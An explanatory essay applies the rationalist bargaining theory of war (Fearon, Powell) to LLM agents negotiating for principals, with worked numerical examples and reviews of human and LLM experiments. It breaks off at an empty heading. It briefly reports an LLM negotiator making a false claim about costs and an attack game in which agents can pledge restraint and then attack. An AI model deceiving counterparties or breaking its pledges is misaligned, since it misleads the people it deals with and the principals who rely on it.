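# Can AI agents solve the commitment problems that make rational actors fight?

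## Why fighting is a puzzle for rational actors

The bargaining model of war is a theory from political science that treats war as a failure to reach a deal both sides would have preferred. Fighting destroys things of value. Two governments that fight over a province and then draw a new border could have drawn the same border without the deaths and expense. If both governments reason well, something must have kept them from that deal, and the theory is meant to explain what. Political scientists built it for states, and legal scholars use a similar model to explain why some lawsuits go to trial. Since about 2020 researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), most recently to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Firms have begun to use LLMs in purchasing and contract negotiations. This raises the questions of whether LLMs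 fail to settle for the same reasons as people and states, and whether they can bind themselves to a promise in ways that people and states cannot.

### The bargaining range

James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gave the theory its standard form. Fearon set aside leaders who reason badly and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He thought both kinds matter in practice, but he wanted to know why leaders would still fight if they reasoned well and shared in the losses.

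Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a stake worth 1, such as a territory, a market or a sum of money. If they fight, A wins the whole stake with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Each side also pays a cost, cA for A and cB for B, so A can expect p − cA from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − cB. If they settle instead, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. A does better than by fighting if x is more than p − cA. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to fighting. This bargaining range is never empty as long as fighting costs something.

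With even odds (p = 0.5) and costs of 0.1 each, fighting is worth 0.4 to either side. A will accept any share above 0.4, and B will let A have any share below 0.6, so the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width, 0.2, equals their combined costs of fighting. If A were stronger, with p = 0.8, the range would move to between 0.7 and 0.9 and keep its width. B would get a poor deal but still prefer it to war. In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off.

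An expected net gain is not enough to explain why a state went to war, though people often give it as the reason. In the worked example, both sides expect to gain from war, since 0.4 is more than nothing, yet both would rather have half the stake in peace. Fearon makes a similar complaint about the argument from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish aggression. Anarchy explains why nobody stops a war, but without further steps it does not explain why two governments would choose an outcome that both could improve on.

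The result rests on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the sides estimate it differently. The stake must divide finely enough for some share to fall inside the range. Neither side can enjoy gambling. Aversion to risk widens the range. If each side values a share at its square root, an even-odds fight is worth no more to it than a certain quarter of the stake, so any share for A between 0.25 and 0.75 beats fighting even when war costs nothing. A taste for risk narrows the range and can eliminate it. If each side values a share at its square, neither would accept less than about 0.71 in place of a costless fight at even odds, and no split can give both that much. Fearon likens such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception.

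### Three candidate causes

Since a range exists under these conditions, two rational sides that fight must be unable to find a settlement within it, or unable to rely on one they have found. Fearon considers three possible reasons.

Private information is something one side knows and the other does not, such as its strength or its cost of fighting. It can keep the two sides from seeing which splits both would prefer to fighting. If both players in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Something like this happened before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 1. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi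 in holding that two fully rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement between rational leaders must come from evidence that only one of them has. Private information does not explain war by itself, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. The theory has to add that each may gain by misleading the other.

A commitment problem arises when a deal both sides want fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nothing can stop that side from doing so. This can happen even when both sides have complete information. A buyer who will pay only after delivery and a seller who will deliver only after payment can agree on a price and still not trade if no court can enforce the deal. Between states, the problem usually comes from a power shift, which is a change over time in each side's chance of winning a fight. The side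 that grows stronger then has a reason to reopen the settlement.

The third candidate is an indivisible stake. Suppose that A must have either all of it or none, as with the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian war. The only possible shares are then 0 and 1, and both lie outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Fearon accepts the logic but finds it the least convincing of the three. States can compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another issue. They could also toss a coin, which in the worked example gives each side 0.5 on average without the losses of a war. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to divide construction contracts among families and so avoided expensive wars. The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that the real problem in such cases is that states can't commit to the result of the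 coin toss, which would leave only two basic causes of war.

If rational leaders often fought because they had private information about their own strength, a leader facing an unexpectedly firm opponent should sometimes have concluded that victory was less likely than it had seemed. Fearon acknowledged that he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Leaders do, however, very commonly revise their opinion of how willing the other side is to fight. Uncertainty about the opponent's cost of fighting is therefore the better supported version of the private-information explanation, and it is also easier to work through in numbers.

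### How uncertainty about costs leads to a fight

In a variant of the same dispute, the odds are still even and A's cost of fighting is still 0.1, but B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.4, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. This is a two-type version of a model that Fearon solves for a continuum of possible costs.

If B's cost is low, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to it, so it will concede up to 0.6. If its cost is high, fighting is worth only 0.1, so it will concede up to 0.9. By convention, B accepts when the two options are equally good. Only two demands make sense for A. A demand of 0.6 is safe, because B accepts it whatever its cost. A demand of 0.9 is the most a high-cost B will accept, but a low-cost B will fight, leaving A with 0.4. Any demand between 0.6 and 0.9 carries the same risk of war as 0.9 but gives A less if B accepts. Economists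 call the higher demand screening, because only one type of opponent accepts it.

Let q be the probability A assigns to B's cost being high. Demanding 0.9 is worth 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.5q to A, which is more than the safe 0.6 when q is above 0.4.

| A's belief that B's cost is high | Value to A of demanding 0.6 | Value to A of demanding 0.9 | Chance of a fight if A demands 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
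| 20% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20% |

If A's belief is accurate, a fight is most likely when that belief is just above the 40% threshold. Below the threshold, A plays safe and there is no fight. Slightly above it, A gambles and ends up in a fight almost 60% of the time. At 50%, the gamble raises A's expected share by 0.05 but destroys 0.1 of the joint stake on average, because the two sides fight half the time and each fight destroys 0.2.

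Neither A nor B makes a mistake here. A's demand and B's rule for answering it form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy. After a refusal, A knows that B's cost is low and would prefer to go back to demanding 0.6. But if B expected a milder second demand, a high-cost B would also have reason to refuse the first, and A could no longer learn anything about B's cost from a refusal.

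Letting B announce its cost before A makes the demand does not help either. The announcement is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody. If A asked for less after hearing "my cost is low", B would say so whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves that in his version of the game, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, it demands the same whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

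One objection to this approach is that private information and the lack of an enforcer are always present between states, while war is rare, so these constants cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Fearon concedes this but answers that a worked model shows which quantities make the difference. In the example, they are A's belief and the costs of fighting. A would start to gamble once its belief reached 25% if fighting cost it nothing, but only at about 57% if fighting cost it 0.3. An experimenter can change such quantities one at a time, which is impossible with historical cases.

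### What fighting means for an LLM agent

An LLM agent is a large language model that has a goal and can choose actions, which here are offers, acceptances and attacks. It negotiates on behalf of a principal, which can be a person, firm or state. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "agent" and "principal" in much this way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, though they acknowledge that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear.

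Such an agent can "fight" without weapons. When parties' interests partly overlap and partly clash, Hammond and colleagues count an outcome as conflict if one party could have been made better off without making another worse off. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies a similar test to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It calls a conflict costly if all the agents would have preferred some other outcome. Fearon calls war inefficient in the same sense. Experiments with LLM agents model this kind of conflict in at least four ways.

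*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) represents fighting in the plainest way, as an attack. In each period, paired agents chose between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ended as soon as either attacked. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking an agent that does nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other side attacks. Chupilkin deliberately left out numerical payoffs so that the models would not do arithmetic on arbitrary values. As a result, there is no stake to divide and no stated cost of fighting, so a bargaining range in Fearon's sense cannot be calculated. The game can show whether agents keep a peace that both prefer to mutual attack, but not how they would share anything.

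An impasse in a negotiation is the commercial equivalent of fighting. If a seller's cost is 60 and a buyer values the goods at 100, any price in between benefits both, and if they fail to agree, neither gains anything. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes such a negotiation between two copies of the model Claude Sonnet 5, limited to four messages, which ended without a trade and left each side with zero. Another of its negotiations, with GPT-5.1 as buyer and Claude Sonnet 5 as seller, included a false claim about costs, an example of cheap talk.

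Delay can waste as much as a breakdown in bargaining. If a deal loses a tenth of its value with each round of bargaining, two refused offers destroy 0.19 of the stake, about as much as the war in the worked example. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) evaluates LLM agents in supply chains against the theory of bargaining over many rounds with private information. In one model from that literature, a buyer knows the demand for a product and the seller does not, and the two bargain over a quantity and a payment. Even when they reach an agreement, its terms can be distorted, for instance with the wrong quantity.

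The last form is a broken deal, in which an agent accepts terms and then breaks them. In the version of Chupilkin's game with public messages, an agent can pledge restraint and attack anyway, because the messages don't change the rules or the ranking of outcomes.

The comparison with war is inexact in several ways. Neither side wins the stake in an impasse, so the probability of winning, p, is irrelevant, and only how each side fares without a deal matters. Lawsuits are more like war, because a trial has a winner and both parties pay lawyers.

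The losses from fighting also differ. A state that fights loses soldiers and money, whereas an LLM agent in an experiment loses only what a prompt or scoring rule defines as a loss, and it is an open question whether the model tries to maximize its score. In commercial use, the principal bears the loss, which resembles the case Fearon set aside, where the person who decides on war does not bear the losses. Fearon also ruled out gamblers because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, but there is no such general fact about language models.

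The largest gap between the theory and AI agents is rationality. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told LLM negotiators what the other side valued. Early in their written reasoning, the agents formed an accurate picture of those preferences, but this did not reliably get them better deals. The final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. An agent like this in A's position might know that B's cost is probably high and still never make the higher demand. It would then be more peaceful than the theory predicts, for reasons the theory does not cover. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites earlier tests by Davidson and colleagues (2024), in which models often accepted offers worse than an available alternative and lost track of their goals between rounds. Models have improved a great deal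 since, so the 2024 results are weak evidence about current agents, but the findings of Cosentino and colleagues are harder to attribute to outdated models.

Chupilkin concludes from such differences that the results do not transfer directly to states, because LLM agents are not human decision-makers and their behavior reflects training data and prompts. That caution matters less to anyone studying the agents themselves. For them, the bargaining model is a benchmark that predicts what rational agents would do in a given game, and a departure from that prediction is a finding about the agents.

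### How the framework reached AI research

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) did much to bring these ideas to computer scientists. It proposed a field of research, Cooperative AI, on how people and machines can find ways to improve their joint welfare, and organized the field around four abilities that cooperation requires. Understanding other agents and communicating with them address failures of information. Commitment addresses the failures that remain when information is perfect. On this point the paper relies directly on Fearon and Powell, citing their argument that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of informational or commitment problems. Institutions, such as norms, courts and reputation systems, can support the other three abilities.

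Their standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both players know the whole game, so better communication changes nothing. If one could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other would want to cooperate too, and the dilemma would be gone. Similarly, a driver who is blocking the road while waiting for a parking space would let the cars behind pass if their drivers could commit to not taking the space. Dafoe and colleagues add that the two kinds of problem are often intertwined in practice, and that a solution to one can substitute for a solution to the other.

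The Effective Altruism Foundation published another research agenda, on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI. In a comment beneath it, its author explains that the commitment problem remains even when both sides have complete information and the stakes can be divided. So an AI system that only got better at gathering and sharing information would leave part of the problem unsolved.

Hammond and colleagues applied the framework to groups of advanced AI agents. They separate miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to act together, from conflict, where their goals differ, and they list information asymmetries and commitment problems among the risk factors. They argue that miscoordination should tend to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But bargaining failures come from strategic incentives, so general advances in AI may not remove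 them by default, and greater capability could even make conflict worse.

The screening example supports them. A already calculates perfectly. A more intelligent A would estimate the chance of a high-cost B more accurately, but would still gamble whenever that chance was above 40%. A way for B to prove its cost would prevent the fight, but intelligence alone does not provide one. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same view with a different argument, that bargaining well is a distinct skill and that humans, though competent at many things, still fight wars.

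The words "by default" allow a more hopeful reading, because Hammond and colleagues also think AI systems could search a wider range of possible settlements, monitor agreements and mediate. Advanced systems may gain new ways to make credible commitments and to let others inspect them, in which case progress would help by changing the game the agents play.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that agents could avoid some kinds of conflict if they were good enough at making credible commitments and disclosing private information. They could still fight because they failed to coordinate or because they preferred conflict for its own sake. So if two LLM agents fight in an experiment, we can't assume that one of Fearon's causes is responsible.

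## How the inability to commit leads to war

In the screening example, A and B fight only because A does not know B's cost. A commitment problem can cause a war even when A knows this cost, because of what one side will do later. The example therefore needs a second period.

### A war with no uncertainty

Suppose the stake yields 1 today and another 1 tomorrow, as a province yields taxes year after year. If A and B fight today, each loses 0.1 and the winner keeps the stake in both periods. If they don't, they divide today's stake, and tomorrow B offers A a share of tomorrow's. A can then accept or fight, with each side again losing 0.1 if they fight. Both sides care as much about tomorrow as about today. A's chance of winning is 0.8 today but will fall to 0.2 tomorrow, and both know it.

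Fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A, so B will offer 0.1 and A will accept. Today, B can concede at most the whole of today's stake, which is worth 1, so peace is worth at most 1.1 to A. Fighting today gives A an 80% chance of a prize worth 2, less the cost of 0.1, for an expected value of 1.5. Since this is more than peace can offer, A attacks.

B expects only 0.3 from this war and would give up a lot to avoid it. Suppose B gave up all of today's stake and also promised A a share of tomorrow's. A would prefer that deal to war if the promised share were above 0.5, and B would prefer it if the share were below 0.7. As in the one-period case, the width of this bargaining range equals the combined costs of fighting. But once tomorrow comes, B need give A only 0.1, whatever it promised. A knows this, so it ignores the promise.

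Suppose A's chance of winning is p1 today and p2 tomorrow. Fighting today is worth 2 × p1 − 0.1 to A, and peace is worth at most 1 + p2 − 0.1, which A gets if B gives up all of today's stake. A therefore attacks if p2 is less than 2 × p1 − 1. When p1 is 0.8, this threshold is 0.6, so B can give A enough of today's stake to make up for a fall to 0.6, but not for a larger one.

| A's chance today | Value to A of fighting today | A attacks if its chance tomorrow is below |
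|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | (never attacks) |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

If the two sides are evenly matched, A never attacks, because today's stake alone is worth more to it than a war. The danger of war is greatest when one side dominates now but expects to lose its lead.

Higher costs of fighting do not necessarily prevent war. If each side lost 0.3 in a war, fighting today would still be worth 1.3 to A. Tomorrow A could no longer credibly threaten to fight, so B would offer it nothing, and peace would be worth at most 1 to A. If A made tomorrow's offer instead, it could demand 0.5, the most B would concede rather than fight. Together with all of today's stake, that would give A 1.5, so it would have no reason to attack. Bargaining power also matters at the original costs. If A makes tomorrow's offer, it attacks only if its chance of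 winning will fall below 0.4, rather than 0.6.

### Preventive war

Political scientists call a war preventive when a declining side starts it while still strong. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. Fearon models the problem over infinitely many periods, with the same logic as in the example. He concludes that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, whereas the usual account is that it fears a later attack. In the example, A attacks today even though nobody would fight tomorrow if today passed peacefully. Fearon interprets the war over Kuwait this way. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, its control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining leverage over the United States, even though it would not have invaded.

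This can happen even if B is neither greedy nor deceitful. A understands B's motives perfectly and knows that B would like to avoid a war. A still distrusts B because B's situation will give it no reason to hand over more than 0.1.

Before the First World War, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but in Fearon's view nobody could have enforced such a deal, so it was not worth proposing. He presents this as only part of the explanation for the war. Early in the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way with Serbia. The prospect of decline made them more willing to risk war, and private information may explain the rest.

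B could also avoid the war by staying weaker. If it limited its growth so that A's chance fell only to 0.6, A would accept today's stake plus 0.5 tomorrow, and B would end up with 0.5 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. States do sometimes create demilitarized zones or abandon arms programs, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not always limit themselves in some such way. One obstacle is that the limit must be hard to reverse. If B can promise not to arm and then arm overnight, A is still relying on a promise it cannot enforce.

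### First-strike advantage

A preemptive war starts because attacking first is an advantage in itself. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate. Chupilkin's attack game for LLM agents uses the same ranking of outcomes.

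Suppose two sides dispute a stake worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning, but a side that attacks while the other holds back wins with probability 0.65. Attacking first is then worth 0.55, so each side would need at least 0.55 of the stake to prefer peace, and no division can give both that much. An equal split would still be better for both than fighting at even odds (0.5 against 0.4), but neither could count on the other to respect it. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.55, each side would need just 0.45, and an equal split would hold without any enforcement. Peace becomes unsustainable without enforcement when that chance exceeds 0.6, because the difference between a side's odds when it attacks first and when it is attacked first is then greater than the combined costs of war.

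Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first has often caused wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the set of deals that both sides would keep, which makes it more likely that private information will prevent a deal.

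### Bargaining over sources of power

Sometimes the territory in dispute makes its owner stronger. A state that gives up a mountain pass or an oil field may face further demands that it can no longer resist. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of the government's main reasons was that it could not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more.

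Concessions that shift future bargaining power need not lead to war or collapse. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division determines the odds of winning a war in the next round. If the odds change smoothly with territory, the states never fight. One state takes the other's land in slices, each just small enough that the victim prefers giving it up to going to war. If extra land adds little to a state's military strength, the process approaches a stable division. If it adds a lot and the initial division is unequal enough, the larger state gradually takes all or nearly all of the smaller one's territory, still without a war.

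War becomes possible if the odds of winning it jump at some point, for instance when one state gains the far bank of a river. Ceding territory in smaller slices then can't keep the shift in power gradual. Fearon suggests that firms dividing a market could face the same problem, since a firm with a larger market share does better in a price war.

### One mechanism behind the three forms

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) aims to show that a large and rapid shift in power is common to three seemingly separate causes of war: declining power, the advantage of surprise and strategic territory. Without a common mechanism, "commitment problem" would be little more than a label for wars between parties that cannot sign enforceable contracts.

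Powell considers parties who divide a flow of benefits over time and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Each can use force to lock in a share of the flow, but force destroys some of it, and the share each can lock in changes over time. The rising party wants to buy off its opponent. It can hand over everything available now, but it can credibly promise only the future benefits left after it takes as much as it could then get by force, because it would never settle for less. If these two amounts together are worth less than what the opponent can lock in today, the opponent fights. Equivalently, Powell shows that war occurs when the rise in what the rising party can secure by force exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the total benefits minus the combined amount the two parties can secure by force today.

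In the two-period example, B can secure 0.3 by fighting today and 0.7 by fighting tomorrow, a rise of 0.4. The two periods are worth 2 in total. A can secure 1.5 of that by force and B can secure 0.3, which leaves a surplus of 0.2. The rise is larger than the surplus, so there is war. The condition gives the lower of the two thresholds found earlier, a 0.4 chance of A winning tomorrow, because it assumes that B will leave A as much as it credibly can. Below 0.4, A attacks no matter who makes tomorrow's offer. Between 0.4 and 0.6, A attacks only if B makes the offer.

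A first-strike advantage fits the same condition. A side that bargains gives up the chance to strike first and hands it to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. When the territory at stake is strategic, conceding it causes the shift. Powell also qualifies Fearon's finding that even a tiny jump in the odds of winning can cause a war between patient states. The finding holds if the side demanding land makes all the offers. If the side giving up the land makes them and war destroys a tenth of all future benefits, the jump must be at least 11 percentage points to cause war.

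Powell argues that war over an indivisible stake, such as a throne, also results from a commitment problem. Both sides would rather toss a coin than fight, but the loser of the toss gets 0 by accepting the result and 0.4 by fighting at even odds, so it fights. The same reasoning applies to leaders who enjoy gambling. No fixed share may satisfy them, but a lottery with the same odds as the war gives them the gamble without the losses from fighting. Powell compares such a lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He concludes that a taste for risk is a commitment problem too, and that a deal better than war always exists if the parties know the same things.

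This argument is logically convincing, but identifying commitment as the obstacle does little to remove it. Someone who wants to prevent a war over a throne still has to find a lottery whose loser will accept the result.

The single mechanism doesn't cover everything in Powell's own paper either. If keeping the peace requires both sides to spend heavily on arms forever, a war that ends the need for those arms may use up fewer resources, even without a shift in power. Patient states will fight if war destroys 15% of their joint resources and mutual deterrence uses up 20% in every period. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

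### How fighting could end the problem

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise the objection that the commitment problems described by Fearon and Powell do not easily explain how most wars end. When private information causes a war, the fighting reveals each side's strength and resolve until both know enough to settle. Fighting does not create an enforcer, but it can remove a commitment problem if the winner eliminates the loser, as in the two-period example, where one side ends up owning everything. Yet of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 67 that stopped short of total victory. If the two sides could make peace with the commitment problem still in place, that problem can hardly have been the reason they fought. The political scientist Erik Gartzke had concluded that every rationalist explanation of war must involve private information.

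Leventoğlu and Slantchev disagree with Gartzke, arguing that fighting destroys what makes a surprise attack worthwhile. In their worked example, two equal sides each start with 30 units of resources and dispute a prize worth 12. Each side loses 1 unit in every battle, and every battle has an 18% chance of making one side collapse, after which the survivor takes all that remains. If only one side attacks, only the other can collapse. The sides can negotiate before every battle and have no private information. Yet unless one side collapses first, they fight 12 battles and make peace in the thirteenth period.

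Just before the twelfth battle, 50 units remain, so an equal split would give each side 25. A side that agreed to the split and then attacked by surprise would have an 18% chance of gaining 48. If the attack failed to finish the war, the two sides would make peace in the next period with 24 each. Betrayal is therefore worth about 28.3, more than the 25 from keeping the deal. One period later, 48 units remain, so an equal split gives each side 24. The deal now holds because a failed surprise attack would lead to six more battles before the next chance for peace, which makes betrayal worth slightly less than 24.

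Peace fails in the twelfth period because both sides know they will settle at the next opportunity, so neither can believably threaten a long war as punishment for betrayal. From the sixth period on, a believable threat to fight to exhaustion would have been enough to secure peace, but neither side would carry it out. When they finally settle, each has 24 units left, less than the 30 either could have kept by giving up the whole prize at the start.

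The model answers the objection in principle, since rational sides with full information first fight and then settle, but its numbers do not match the historical record very well. With an 18% risk of collapse in each battle, the two sides survive all 12 battles only about 9% of the time, so most wars in the example end in total victory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev chose the numbers for illustration, and other numbers might fit better. A more serious limitation is that the shift in power in their model comes from surprise. They expect the result to hold for other kinds of shift because the mechanism is the same, but battles do not stop a rival's economy from growing unless they damage it badly enough.

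### When both problems occur together

Real disputes often combine uncertainty with commitment problems. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, describes Britain in the 1930s as a declining state that did not know how much a rising one wanted. Concessions were better than war if Hitler's aims were limited, but if they were unlimited, it was better to fight, and to fight early. Britain made concessions and learned from what followed. In a model with private information alone, this learning should have led to peace, because a state that knows what its opponent will accept always prefers conceding it to fighting. Instead, Britain became more confident in 1939 that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and it went to war. Hitler was uncertain too, but uncertainty explains the timing of the war better than why it happened. Powell thinks Hitler would probably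 not have forced the crisis over Poland that spring if he had known that Britain would fight, but in the summer of 1940 he attacked Britain knowing that it would not give in.

*Information, Commitment, and War* (Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba, 2011) combines information and commitment problems in one model. In the model, learning through fighting can prolong a war, and a war can become less likely to end in a settlement the longer it lasts. A side's aims also grow as it becomes more certain that its opponent will be too strong in the future.

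One side may also be able to hide a shift in power from the other. In a variant of the two-period example that ignores the cost of arming, A's chance of winning stays at 0.8 unless B arms today, which cuts it to 0.2, and A finds out tomorrow. If B does not arm, A gets 0.8 today and 0.7 tomorrow, and B gets 0.5 in total. If A could see B arming, it would attack at once and leave B with 0.3, so B would not arm. If A cannot see it, B can accept the same terms today, arm, and take 0.9 tomorrow, for a total of 1.1.

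A will suspect this. Let r be the probability A assigns to B's arming. Even if A gets all of today's stake, peace is worth only 1.7 − 0.6r to it, which is less than the 1.5 it expects from attacking if r is above one third. A may therefore attack even when it believes B is probably not arming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) reach the same conclusions with their own model in *Known Unknowns*, where peace prevails if military investment is perfectly visible, but states may strike without conclusive evidence if investment can stay hidden.

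Uncertainty can also prevent a war. If r is only 0.2, some division will satisfy A. One time in five, B will have armed, and power will then shift peacefully, even though A would have fought to stop the shift if it had foreseen it. *Peaceful Uncertainty* makes a similar point about states that have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars between such states, but models in which states foresee every shift predict too many wars.

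*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) lets the side that makes a demand withdraw it after the other has accepted, and finds the same risk of war as when accepted deals are binding. Accepting a demand reveals private information about what a side will concede, and if nobody enforces the agreement, the other side could use this to demand more. In the screening example, however, a demand of 0.9 is already the most that a high-cost B will concede, so A gains nothing by reopening the deal once B has accepted.

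That result depends on the balance of power staying the same after B accepts. So an experiment that removes enforcement creates a commitment problem only if one side has something to gain later by breaking its word.

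## Experiments that tell the causes of conflict apart

States that cannot commit to an agreement usually also hide information from one another, so these two causes of war seldom appear separately in history. In a laboratory, an experimenter can remove one cause and keep the other. Political scientists have done this with people, and their designs need only some changes to work with LLM agents.

### Experiments with people

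The political scientist Kai Quek put both causes into one game in *Rationalist Experiments on War*. Players A and B dispute a prize of 10 points, and a war costs each of them 2. A is the rising side here, the reverse of the earlier two-period example. The two are equally strong in the first stage, when A demands a share and B either agrees or goes to war. If B agrees, A becomes stronger and confirms its demand in a second stage, and B again agrees or fights. A war in the first stage gives each side half the prize minus its cost, or 3 points. A war in the second stage gives A 70% of the prize and B 30%, which leaves B with 1 point after the cost.

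The two conditions differ in whether the software enforces A's first demand. In one, the software locks that demand, so A can ask for 7 points and leave B with 3. B has no reason to fight, because an immediate war would also bring B 3 points. In the other, A can change its demand in the second stage, after B has given up the chance to fight on equal terms. A would then ask for 9 points, because fighting would bring B only 1. If B foresees this, B will fight immediately and take the 3 points.

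Quek also varied what the players knew. In one group, both players knew that each had a cost of 2. In the other, each player knew only their own cost and that the opponent's was 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The theory makes a prediction for each combination of conditions.

| | A's demand is locked | A can change its demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs known | No war | War every time |
| Opponent's cost hidden | Some risk of war | War every time |

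War is already certain in the right-hand column, so hiding the costs can't make it more likely. Only the games with a locked demand can show an effect of private information.

Even there, the design makes that effect hard to see. An A that does not know B's cost does best by demanding 6 or 7. Both demands are worth 5.4 points on average, but A should expect a war 20% of the time if it demands 6 and 40% of the time if it demands 7. However, the instructions give every player in both groups a cost of 2, and a B with that cost accepts any demand up to 7. If both sides played as the theory predicts, these games would all end peacefully despite A's uncertainty. A war would mean that A had asked for too much or B had refused a profitable deal. An experiment meant to produce wars from private information has to vary the hidden cost from game to game.

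The players in Quek's experiment went through 17 rounds, changing opponents after each, and earned half a dollar per point in nine randomly chosen rounds. In the first ten rounds, everyone played five rounds under each of the two enforcement conditions. Small sums of money are a poor substitute for the stakes of war. Quek suggests that the commitment problem could be more severe in war than in the experiment, since people may trust an opponent less when lives depend on it.

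Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the commitment problem alone, in a game where everyone knew all the numbers. A stake of 1 came up again in every period. A made all the offers, and its chance of winning a war rose from 30% in the first period to 70% in the second, where it stayed. War cost each side 0.2 and gave the winner every later stake. Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each period, which was either 30% or 70%. If c is B's cost, δ the chance of continuing, and p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, B fights in the first period when

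δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so no first offer can satisfy B and the theory predicts war every time. With δ at 0.3, the left side is negative, and A can avoid war by offering B about 0.73 of the first stake. A longer future makes war more likely here because B has more to lose from its later weakness, whereas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it usually makes cooperation more likely.

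Tingley recruited 72 students, 36 for each condition. Each student played every other member of a group of 12, and then the whole group did it again. In this second repetition, B refused 63% of first offers when the future was long and 51% when it was short (p = .08 on a one-sided test). The difference was much larger among offers of at least 0.7, of which B refused 61% when the future was long and 35% when it was short. In the first repetition, the overall rates were almost the same (54% and 55%), so the students seem to have needed practice.

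The difference between the conditions supports the theory, but the levels are far from the 100% and 0% it predicts. One reason is that with a short future, the average offer in the second repetition was 0.63, well below 0.73, so B was often right to refuse. Other refusals may have come from resentment or confusion. The experiment had no condition with steady power, so it cannot show how often these students would have fought without a commitment problem.

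In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) also randomly assigned the conditions for a commitment problem to estimate how they affect bargaining. Pynadath, Wang and Marsella studied private information in *Computational Models of Human Behavior in Wartime Negotiations*. They had 240 people play war games against a software opponent that knew the odds of winning a battle, while the people did not. Most changes in people's offers between rounds were increases, as screening theory predicts. Contrary to another prediction, people took longer to settle in the game where they could learn less from fighting (3.1 rounds on average, against 2.0). Because none of the people played with known odds, the study shows how people bargain under uncertainty but not how many of the wars the uncertainty caused.

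### A design for LLM agents

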